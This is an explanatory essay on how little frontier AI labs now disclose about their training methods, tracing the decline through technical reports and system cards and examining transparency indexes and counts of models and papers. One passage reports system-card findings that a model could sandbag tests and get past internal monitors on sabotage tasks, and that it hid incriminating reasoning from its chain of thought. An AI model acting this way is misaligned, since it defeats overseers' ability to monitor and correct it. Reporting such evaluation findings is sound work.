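# Declining disclosure of frontier training methods and what outsiders can know about unpublished industrial AI work

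## How a frontier model is built and what gets published about it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets those numbers by running the program on an enormous quantity of text. Few organisations can pay to train models at or near the highest capability of the day. Those that can, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, industry produced over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. The chapter also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

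Anyone who wants to know how the best models are built therefore needs to find out what the labs disclose, what outsiders can infer about the rest, and how long a technique stays inside a lab before a public paper describes it. These questions are easier to answer with some knowledge of the work that goes into a model.

### From small experiments to a released model

The fullest public accounts of how models are built come from developers well below the frontier, who build much smaller models. Frontier labs probably go through the stages in much the same order, but their budgets are very different.

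Building a model starts with small experiments, because nobody can calculate in advance which of the many possible designs will train best. A team takes a design that already works, changes one thing, trains a small version and compares the two, a test engineers call an ablation. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes in detail how the company did this for its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3. The usual test model had 1 billion parameters and trained on 45 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which took about a day and a half on eight GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. The team felt safe dropping a change that hurt the small model, but wanted a longer run before trusting one that helped. Intuition was a poor guide, since training on scientific papers can make a small model worse even though they look like ideal training text.

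A full public description of this stage would list every change the team tried, at what scale, and what happened, including failures. Published reports rarely come close, and Hugging Face complains that they "only show what worked". Ablations and debugging for SmolLM3 took 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main training run. Whole companies appear to spend a still larger share on exploration. Denain and Wu, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. Their estimates for the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, over slightly later periods, are 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on experiments, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. These estimates have wide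 error bars and measure spending rather than computation.

Hugging Face considers data preparation the most influential stage, apart from how fast a team can iterate. Developers collect web pages, code, books and papers, remove duplicates, filter out poor text and decide how much of each kind to use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, for which the Allen Institute for AI assembled a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and drew from it a training mix of 5.9 trillion. The institute wrote new software to find duplicates at that scale and converted a large collection of academic PDFs into plain text.

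In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documents behind 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria for describing pre-training. Fifteen of the criteria concern data: how the developer acquired it, how they processed it, and what the resulting collection contains. Naming a source reveals little of this. For example, a developer who names only Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, has not disclosed which pages they used or how they processed them.

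Pre-training comes next, and is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model works through the data mix, predicting each next token, and the software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 GPUs. That includes mid-training, a shorter phase near the end in which the mix shifts towards mathematics, code and worked examples. During these weeks, staff mostly monitor the run and fix problems. The SmolLM3 team had to start again after 1 trillion tokens because a bug in how they had split the model across processors had left half the weights badly initialised. The ordinary training curve looked fine, and they caught the fault only because the model did worse on test questions than they expected. A full account would give the architecture, parameter count, number of tokens, settings,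 hardware, duration, any restarts and the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP). Compute is often missing. Only two of Islam and Zaman's 41 entries met the compute criterion for the final run, though some others gave partial figures such as GPU-hours.

After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to do so. Developers show it example answers to imitate, then pairs of better and worse answers to tell apart. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and software rewards successful attempts, such as a mathematical answer that a program can check. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that the final target dataset is often orders of magnitude smaller than the pre-training corpus. Post-training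 involves more trial and error per token, though. Ettinger and colleagues remark that its theory is less developed, so they ran each stage several times with different settings. Post-training took them about nine days, even with a recipe they had already worked out on smaller models. To describe post-training fully, a developer would have to publish the example answers and who or what wrote them, the problems, the rules for rewarding success, and the number of failed training attempts.

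Developers evaluate a model throughout the building process, using public benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), private tests of their own, and conversation with the model. Through such conversation, the SmolLM3 team discovered that their own software had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that set a model's behaviour) from the training data. Private tests are hard for an outsider to judge, and a high score on a public benchmark proves little if its questions have leaked into the training text. A full description would therefore report how far the training data and the tests overlap. None of the 41 entries in Islam and Zaman's audit met that criterion, although some reported overlap for selected benchmarks.

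Deployment is the last stage. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, notes that companies typically use and test models internally for months before releasing them. It cites a model that OpenAI had reported as performing at gold-medal level on a leading mathematics competition but did not plan to release for months. During this period, engineers make the model cheaper to run, write its standing instructions, and add filters and monitoring. A full description of this stage would include the date the lab first used the model in its own research and any later changes made to the model under the same name.

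### Papers, reports, cards and releases

Developers publish several kinds of document, and an outsider learns quite different things from each.

A research paper describes one technique or finding, with experiments that isolate its effect. It usually goes through peer review at some point and need not accompany a product. The mid-training paper is an example, since it deals with a single phase of training. A technical report accompanies a particular model and describes how the developer built it and how it performs, usually without peer review. The developer decides what to include, so the amount of detail varies. The Olmo 3 technical report gives settings, running times and even the days lost to unstable hardware, whereas OpenAI left the model's size out of its 2023 GPT-4 technical report.

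System cards grew out of model cards, a standard form for documenting a single model that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the wider version, on the reasoning that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product. A University of Göttingen guide says system cards usually cover capabilities, limits, known risks, test results and safety measures, for readers such as regulators, auditors and institutional buyers. Safety tests dominate the cards from frontier labs. The first part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concerns chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, meaning the danger that the model acts against its developer's intentions. These tests are valuable, but they don't explain how Anthropic trained the model.

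Developers have no agreed template for documenting their models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of recent documentation, found that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections, while xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, and Google's for Gemini 3 had sections on training data and architecture. Across 100 model cards, the same review found technical categories present more than 90% of the time. Presence is a weak measure, though, because a section on training data counts whether it contains one sentence or ten pages.

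Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them, probe them and train them further. The files show the model's architecture and parameter count, but not its training data or the experiments that led to it. Islam and Zaman's open-weight entries met an average of 5.19 of the 24 criteria, while their fully open entries, for which developers also provided substantial access to training code and data, averaged 16.07. They acknowledge that some of this gap is built in, because access to code and data helps define the groups and also earns points.

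*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Swiss public-sector model, defines full openness along five axes: weights, data, code, recipes and values, meaning the published principles that guide the model's behaviour. Other recent fully open releases are similar. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with the state of the model after every major stage, the training settings, the data mixtures, the code and the test procedures, and the Olmo 3 team published its training logs as well. Outsiders can retrace the work from material like this.

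Xu and colleagues also concede that fully open models are becoming rare and still trail open-weight ones in capability, while the most capable models are available only through their owners' interfaces. So outsiders can study from end to end how fully open models are made, but not how the models they most want to know about are made.

### What a printed recipe can tell about a kitchen

In the terms statisticians use for this kind of problem, the population is everything one wants to know about, the sampling frame is the list one can draw examples from, and coverage is the share of the population that appears on the list.

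Outsiders judge how frontier models are built from the work that labs choose to publish. The population is everything the labs do, including the methods they tried and dropped, and the sampling frame is the published work. If labs chose what to publish at random, even a small amount of published work would give a fair but slightly imprecise picture, and publishing more would make it more precise.

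But owners do not choose recipes at random. Suppose the kitchen has 200 recipes, of which 160 take twenty minutes and 40 take three hours, for an average of 52 minutes. Suppose also that the owner thinks people come for the slow dishes, and so prints 80 of the quick recipes and only 4 of the slow ones. The booklet covers 42% of the repertoire, but its recipes average only about 28 minutes. A reader could wrongly conclude that the kitchen's work is quick and easy, and printing more recipes chosen in the same way would not help. This is selection bias, and it is worst when the choice of what to show depends on the thing being measured.

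Outsiders can see only part of the research and engineering work done inside frontier labs, and that part may not be representative. If labs withhold techniques because they are valuable, the published techniques are a poor guide to the value of the unpublished ones. Published work may well also look cleverer and tidier than the typical day's work behind a model, because labs seldom write papers about problems like a broken data loader. Any benchmark of AI research skill that takes its tasks from public papers has the same sampling problem.

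The selection criteria for Islam and Zaman's audit shaped its result. A model normally needed an official technical report and a base version that outsiders could use, which excluded GPT-5 and the Claude models. All 41 entries are open-weight or fully open. The average score of 8.90 out of 24 therefore describes developers who had already chosen to publish a good deal, and should not be read as the level of disclosure in the industry. Islam and Zaman rightly call their collection a selected sample.

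Labs sometimes publish a technique long after they first used it, so the published share of work done in 2023 can keep rising for years, while almost none of this month's work may be public. An outsider who compares the two periods without allowing for this delay could mistake late publication for lasting secrecy, or the reverse.

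## What technical reports disclosed, from GPT-3 to 2026

OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 in 2020 for a well-funded outside team to attempt a copy. It has not done the same for its main models since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The change is easiest to follow by checking whether developers report a model's parameter count, architecture, training data, training compute, training settings and post-training method.

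### The papers of 2020 and 2022

OpenAI presented GPT-3 in an ordinary research paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The researchers wanted to find out whether a very large model could learn a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, with no further training. They trained eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. For each one, the paper gives the number and width of the layers, the number of attention heads (components that relate each token to earlier ones), the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments to its weights) and the learning rate (how large those adjustments are). An appendix gives the settings of the optimiser, the algorithm that makes the adjustments.

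The GPT-3 paper was almost as thorough about data. The model was trained on 300 billion tokens from five sources, and a table gives the size and share of each. Filtered Common Crawl supplied 60% of the mix, a collection of linked web pages 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and Wikipedia 3%. The team deliberately sampled the better sources more often, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

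Outsiders could rebuild the filter, at least in outline. The team trained a simple classifier to tell curated text from raw Common Crawl and used it to score every page. The team kept a page only if a random draw from a stated probability distribution exceeded one minus the page's score. The formula implies that a page with a score of 1 was always kept, a page with 0.5 was kept about 2.6% of the time, and a page with 0 about 0.2% of the time.

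The GPT-3 paper still has gaps. Brown and colleagues describe the book collections only as "two internet-based books corpora", without identifying the books. They report using Nvidia V100 GPUs, but their account of the training process omits the number. Their list of contributors credits colleagues with writing fast GPU routines, saving memory and splitting the model across processors, but they explain very little of that work. They report no post-training because they did none.

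Two years later DeepMind, now part of Google DeepMind, published a paper that was probably more useful to its competitors. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how a developer should divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted curves to the results in three ways. All three led to roughly the same advice, to increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Earlier research had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, close to one half for each, imply making both about 3.2 times larger.

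Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice on a large model, Chinchilla. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute, 5.76 × 10²³ operations, to train 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Any rival could use the paper to train a better model for the same money. The paper also gave Chinchilla's number of layers, width, batch size, learning rate and optimiser, and the share of its training data that came from each of six sources.

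A reader can estimate a model's training compute from its parameter count and the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues approximate training compute as six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3 that gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. This is about 3,600 petaflop/s-days (one is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), which is consistent with the several thousand that Brown and colleagues reported.

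Developers commonly published parameter and training-token counts at the time, so Hoffmann and colleagues could list both for five of the largest models of the day, from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, AI21 Labs, and Microsoft with Nvidia. Google's paper on its 540-billion-parameter PaLM, published soon afterwards, was similarly detailed.

### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, and what it gave

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes in a few lines how the model was made. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the design used by nearly all large language models. OpenAI pre-trained it on public and licensed data and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers supply the reward. The company gave no "further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction" or "training method", and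 cited competition and safety as its reasons.

The refusal drew complaints within days. Silicon Republic (2023), a technology news site, quoted Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, who objected that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about what was in its training set. It also reported that Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research openly.

Schmidt's complaint was slightly too strong, because a few facts about the data appear in footnotes to the test results. OpenAI had put part of the training questions from GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, into the pre-training mix. It had also accidentally included portions of another benchmark, BIG-bench, and dropped that benchmark from the results when it found out. OpenAI presumably disclosed these facts because they affect how far a reader should trust the scores.

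The system card, which OpenAI attached to the end of the same document, contains more information. *OpenAI* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), records point by point what the company had disclosed about GPT-4. The reviewers credited OpenAI for describing its data curation, its filtering of harmful content, the stages of training and the purpose of each stage, all on the basis of the system card. For example, OpenAI explained there that it had used classifiers and a word list to find documents likely to contain inappropriate erotic content, and had removed them before pre-training. OpenAI received no credit for the size or sources of the data, the compute, the duration of development or the quantity of hardware. A figure to one significant digit would have been enough for data size or compute.

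OpenAI can get credit for describing the stages of training while refusing to discuss its training method because naming a stage is different from explaining how to carry it out. Readers of the card learn that OpenAI used human feedback and roughly why, but not how many examples it took, what settings worked, or how the team decided when to stop.

OpenAI did publish one substantial technical result, about predicting how good a model will be before training it. A run the size of GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the company wanted training methods that behaved the same way at small and large scale, which would let it train a series of small models and extrapolate.

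To predict GPT-4's loss, its error in predicting the next token, OpenAI used the equation L = aCᵇ + c. L is the loss, C is the training compute, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. The exponent b is negative, so each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the gap between L and c by the same fraction. OpenAI fitted a, b and c to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, it predicted the final loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training set. The prediction was very close to the actual loss.

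Loss is abstract, so OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished, this time using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecasts were accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI plotted, and almost as accurate for the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

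OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 reversed a trend on a task called Hindsight Neglect, where performance among smaller models had fallen as model size increased. This result should make readers careful about extrapolation.

These results are hard for anyone else to use. OpenAI drew its graphs with GPT-4's compute set to 1, so they show only ratios, and it did not publish the fitted constants. A competitor learns that accurate prediction across a factor of a thousand or more in compute is possible, but cannot make such a prediction without repeating the work. Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, had published their exponents, so anyone could use them to plan a training run. Outsiders also cannot check the accuracy of OpenAI's forecasts, because they don't have the small models or the internal code it used to test them.

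### Developers that kept publishing

Google's PaLM 2 report, published two months after GPT-4 was released, omitted the model's size and architecture. Other developers kept publishing these details, and most of them also released their models' weights.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts how much text notable models trained on. It labels six models from 2024 and 2025: Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-Max, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and the Allen Institute's Olmo 3. Four are Chinese, and all six except Qwen3-Max are open-weight. The chart labels no model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic after GPT-4.

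This is weak evidence by itself. Stanford HAI chose which points to label, and a point does not prove that the developer disclosed anything, since GPT-4 has one too. But it fits what the reports contain. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 and DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 both give the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the computing used for the final run. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, describes how the company used reinforcement learning to produce that behaviour, with automatic checks that rewarded correct answers. American labs had introduced models of this kind earlier but had explained much less about how they trained them.

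An open-weight model's files reveal its architecture and parameter count, so a developer gives away nothing more by stating these in its report. The developer can still choose whether to describe the data, the compute and the post-training method. For example, the design of OpenAI's gpt-oss open-weight models, released in August 2025, is fully public, but OpenAI described their training data only in broad terms.

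Training code is even scarcer. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI classified, 45 were available through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common kind of release. Only four of the 95 came with open-source training code, and 80 came with no training code. Most developers who let the public download a model therefore withheld its training code.

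Meta had been the largest American company to release the weights of its leading models, but in April 2026 it followed the Llama series with Muse Spark, which is closed. Outsiders who had relied on Llama reports to learn how a big American company trains its models now depend more on Chinese developers and on public or non-profit projects. Chinese reports may not show what an American lab would do, because a method that suits a company with limited access to the best chips may not suit a lab without that limit.

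### From method papers to system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accompanied what the company called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. Its section on data and training has three paragraphs totaling about 150 words. OpenAI states that it trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. It adds that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought (intermediate reasoning in words) before they answer. The last paragraph is a note about test scores for older models.

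The table compares that section with the three earlier documents.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Chinchilla (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-6 Astra (2026), training section |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 70 billion | Withheld | No figure |
| Architecture | 96 layers, 96 attention heads, width 12,288 | 80 layers, 64 attention heads, width 8,192 | Transformer, no details | No description |
| Data sources | Five, with the size and share of each | Six, with the size and share of each | Public and licensed data, no breakdown | "Diverse datasets" |
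| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | Withheld | No figure |
| Training compute | Several thousand petaflop/s-days | 5.76 × 10²³ operations | Withheld | No figure |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 GPUs | Google TPUs, versions 3 and 4 | Withheld | No description |
| Settings | Batch size, learning rate, optimiser | Batch size, learning rate, optimiser | Withheld | No description |
| Post-training | None carried out | Outside the subject of the paper | Human feedback; purpose of stages outlined in the system card | Reinforcement learning, in general terms |

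The GPT-3 paper was already mostly about tests, so the change in how much space each topic gets is not simply a move from method to testing. Going by its contents page, the section on how Brown and colleagues built and tested the models takes up about four of the 38 or so pages before the appendices, which add roughly another page on filtering and settings. Results, together with a study of whether the test questions had leaked into the training data, fill about 23 pages, and misuse, bias and energy use get about five. The method therefore had roughly a tenth of the main text in 2020, compared with about 0.4% for the training section in the Astra card, by a rough count of characters.

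That comparison is a little unfair, since a system card isn't meant to teach others how to train a model, and a lab can publish its methods elsewhere. The Astra card is also very long, and OpenAI has since added appendices about other products, so the share on training looks smaller. But in absolute terms, the training material has gone from four pages with full tables to 150 words with no figures. The GPT-4 document falls between the two, with a technical report at the front and a system card at the back. The technical report mattered more to outsiders who wanted to know how the model was made, and it had already lost most of its content.

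Safety testing has grown greatly over the same period. In 2020, Brown and colleagues studied religious bias by having GPT-3 write 800 short passages for each prompt of the form "Christians are" and counting which words appeared unusually often with each religion. They called their bias analysis preliminary. For Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and reported about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working. On one set of these attacks, the model's resistance rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

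These safety chapters still contain some facts about training. OpenAI says that it built protections for users under 18 into post-training, and that it trained Astra against attacks written by GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Half the prompts in one set of attack tests came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data, so the training data did include attacks from others. OpenAI attributes improvements in alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning, but its summary gives no further detail about them.

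The GPT-4 card had the same pattern, giving details of method where they helped to support a claim about safety. As a result, a list of everything OpenAI has disclosed about Astra's post-training would be mostly about refusals, attacks and protections for teenagers, and a reader might conclude that these were most of the work. OpenAI hardly describes the training that made the model good at programming or mathematics, although that training may well have taken far more effort.

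The cards do disclose unflattering findings. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because it has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI notes that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. An outsider can learn more about what Astra might do from these results than from a parameter count.

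Anthropic also emphasizes evaluations. It introduces its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 as a description of "pre-deployment evaluations" and begins with tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explains that the two products are configurations of a single model with different levels of safeguards. This helps anyone counting frontier models, since two products can come from one training run.

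System cards also change after publication, more often than research papers do. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised it on three later dates that month. It corrected scores on a health benchmark after finding a mistake in its test setup, rewrote part of the alignment section to add limitations, and removed a chart it thought confusing. It also added appendices on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on a set of agents powered by Astra. OpenAI lists these changes at the top of the card, but anyone who quotes a figure from it needs to note the date they read it.

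## Measurements of the decline in disclosure

The comparison of GPT-3, Chinchilla, GPT-4 and Astra rests on four documents from two companies, so other documents might show a different pattern. Several research groups have measured disclosure on a larger scale by scoring companies, counting released models or reviewing tens of thousands of conference papers. Their results do not all agree.

### Scoring companies

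In October 2023, academics at Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they publish about their leading foundation model, a large model that can serve as the base for many products. The team lists 100 pieces of information and awards one point for each that a company publishes in enough detail. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 points cover what goes into a model, such as data, compute and methods, which the team calls upstream. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its architecture, abilities and risks, and the last 36 cover what happens after release, such as rules for users and monitoring for misuse.

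Two members of the team score each company separately on every point. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The team then sends each company its draft scores, and the company can reply with corrections and further information. This stage raised the average 2025 score by 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A company that puts staff time into the exercise will probably score higher than an equally open company that ignores it.

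The total score can mislead readers interested mainly in training methods. Only three of the 100 points concern methods as such: naming the stages of training, stating the objective of each stage, and releasing code that lets others train and run the model. Every point has the same weight, so publishing the terms of a bug bounty, a reward for reporting flaws, earns as much as publishing the size of the training data. DeepSeek's report on R1 explained its use of reinforcement learning more fully than American labs had explained theirs, yet DeepSeek and Alibaba averaged 29 points, below OpenAI's 35.

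The upstream points are a better guide. The 13 companies earned an average of 9.2 of the 34 in 2025. They earned 31% of the points for describing how they acquired data, 26% for compute, and 15% for the properties of the data, which include its size, its mix of languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can inspect or recreate it. On methods, roughly half the companies named their training stages and objectives, and only IBM released the code. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and the French developer Mistral earned no upstream points.

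OpenAI earned 8% of the points for data acquisition, Anthropic 25% and Google 33%. Google also earned 11% of the points for compute, while the other two earned none. None of the three earned any points for data properties. All three earned every point for downstream mitigations, meaning protections and guidance for people who build on the model. A lab that writes thorough system cards and usage policies can therefore reach the middle of the ranking while disclosing very little about training.

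IBM scored 95, the highest total in the index's history, and earned every upstream point. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer, an American company, came second with 72 and put the cost of its model at $7 to $8 million. Wan and colleagues note that developers were most opaque about the models that, by Epoch AI's estimates, probably used the most compute. The fullest disclosures therefore cover much cheaper models than the ones outsiders most want to understand.

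### Why the index rose and then fell

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Source of information | Team searched public material | Companies submitted reports | Seven companies submitted reports; team researched the other six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

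The 2024 rise came only about six months after the first edition. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same indicators and scoring standard, but asked 19 developers to submit reports instead of searching for the information themselves. Fourteen did, and Stanford CRFM's point-by-point record of GPT-4 is one of these reports. On average, each company gave information on 16.6 indicators that it had not previously made public.

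Much of the 21-point rise therefore came from asking companies for information. The gain was still real, because the team published the reports, and several companies disclosed their training compute and hardware for the first time. Other answers were less informative. Several companies, for example, said they had used no human labour to create training data. Gains varied widely between companies. AI21 Labs rose by 50 points, while OpenAI, which the team scored on GPT-4 both times, rose by one.

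The 2023 average may also be slightly too low, because the people searching that year had no AI agent to help them and probably missed some published material. In 2025 the team ran an AI agent alongside its own search for the six companies that had not submitted reports. The agent found relevant information that the people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. At most one of these per company was an upstream indicator, so the missed material should hardly affect the scores for data and compute.

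For 2025, Wan and colleagues changed both the indicators and the companies, which makes the fall from 58 to 40.69 hard to interpret. They deliberately made several indicators stricter. A company could previously earn a point for any clear description of what its model can do, even "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it trained for during post-training. A company that claims outsiders can reproduce its tests now has to publish the code and prompts. A few indicators became easier. For example, companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind. On balance the new test is probably harder, which explains some of the fall.

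The change in which companies were scored also affects the comparison. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index in 2025 and averaged 21.5. The average for the other nine companies, which had also taken part in 2024, works out at about 49. That is 9 points below the 2024 average, compared with a drop of 17 points when the new companies are included. The comparison is still imperfect because the 2024 average includes five developers that had dropped out by 2025.

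The number of companies submitting reports also halved from the year before, to seven of the 23 the team contacted in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this sort of transparency did not suit a business selling to enterprises. The seven that submitted reports scored about 54 on average, against about 25 for the other six companies scored. Submitting a report helps a company's score, but secretive companies are also less likely to submit one, and the averages don't show how much of the gap comes from each effect.

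Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six points or fewer between 2024 and 2025, which a stricter test could easily explain. OpenAI lost 14 and Meta lost 29, although both had submitted reports. Mistral lost 37, but the team had scored it on an open-weight model in 2024 and on a closed one, by then its leading model, in 2025. The company had not necessarily become more secretive about either model.

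The most convincing evidence of a decline comes from specific items that a company used to disclose and no longer does. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported its training compute (6.00 × 10²³ operations), energy use and carbon emissions, but in 2025 it reported none of them, though it remained one of the highest scorers. Fewer companies also now satisfy the indicators for training stages and objectives, which have changed little since 2023.

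Disclosure probably declined between 2024 and 2025, but by less than the headline figure. The index also missed the larger change at OpenAI, because the GPT-4 report came out seven months before the first edition.

### Counting models

Stanford HAI counts by model, and its figures go back further. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had no released training code. By 2023 developers were withholding the code for most notable models, and the gap has widened since. Of the 95 notable models in 2025, 80 had no released training code, four had open-source code, and 11 had code with a restrictive licence or an unclear status.

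This count is simple and, unlike the transparency index, has kept the same definition, but it has weaknesses. Epoch AI staff choose the notable models by hand, for reasons such as state-of-the-art results, historical significance or many citations, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42 of the 95 models, so a decision at one of these companies can change the total substantially. Industry's share of the models has also grown steadily over the past decade. If universities release code more readily than companies do, part of the trend comes from this shift and not from any company becoming more secretive.

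Releasing training code is also a demanding test of disclosure. DeepSeek described R1's training in detail but did not release code that would let others repeat it. A developer can therefore fail this test and still teach outsiders a lot, so the count of 80 does not mean that outsiders know nothing about those models.

Frontier labs have stopped reporting their models' parameter counts. In Stanford HAI's data, published counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI cautions that this probably understates the real growth because figures for several of the most resource-intensive models are missing.

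Outsiders can still estimate training compute without the developer's help, and it appears to be rising. Epoch AI calculates it from the type of hardware and how long the developer ran it, or from the model's architecture and the amount of training data. Where it can do neither, it compares the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. These estimates become less certain as developers disclose less. Stanford HAI says it cannot fully substantiate recent comparisons between American and Chinese models because American developers have not directly reported their compute.

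### Counting papers

Disclosure in research papers, a separate channel, has mostly improved. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined all 56,800 main-track papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check whether each paper linked to its code, used public data, and explained which data were used for training and which for testing. The model also checked for pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm in near-ordinary language), hardware, software versions and experimental settings, and recorded whether at least one author worked in industry.

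Coakley and colleagues checked the model's answers against their own reading of 160 randomly chosen papers. The model was right about industry authors in about 96% of the papers, shared code in 93%, and experimental settings in 80%.

Among papers reporting experiments, the share that both released code and used public data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible findings rose from 28% to 64%, but that estimate deserves little weight because it relies on an earlier study in which researchers reproduced six of seven papers with code and data, and five of 15 with data alone.

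The share of papers with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since. Over the same period, documentation in industry papers improved relative to academic papers. Coakley and colleagues compared the two groups on each of the seven items, at each conference, in each year. Academic papers usually did better until 2017, and industry papers have more often done better since 2018. Over the whole period, industry papers did better in 200 comparisons and academic papers in 177, with one tie, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

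Counting wins also leaves out how large the differences were and which items mattered most. In 2024 academic papers still shared code more often at all five conferences. Industry papers did better at describing how they had divided their data into training and test sets, which is useful to readers and which a company gives up little by sharing. The finding that industry documentation has improved is therefore true only for some items, and not for code, the item most useful to a competitor.

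Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic work, written by people trained in universities about methods that no longer give their employers an advantage. This would explain both trends, but they did not test it. They also conclude that fewer industry papers are now appearing, but their percentages do not establish this. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the number of industry papers would have fallen only if industry's share had dropped by more than about 45% over those three years.

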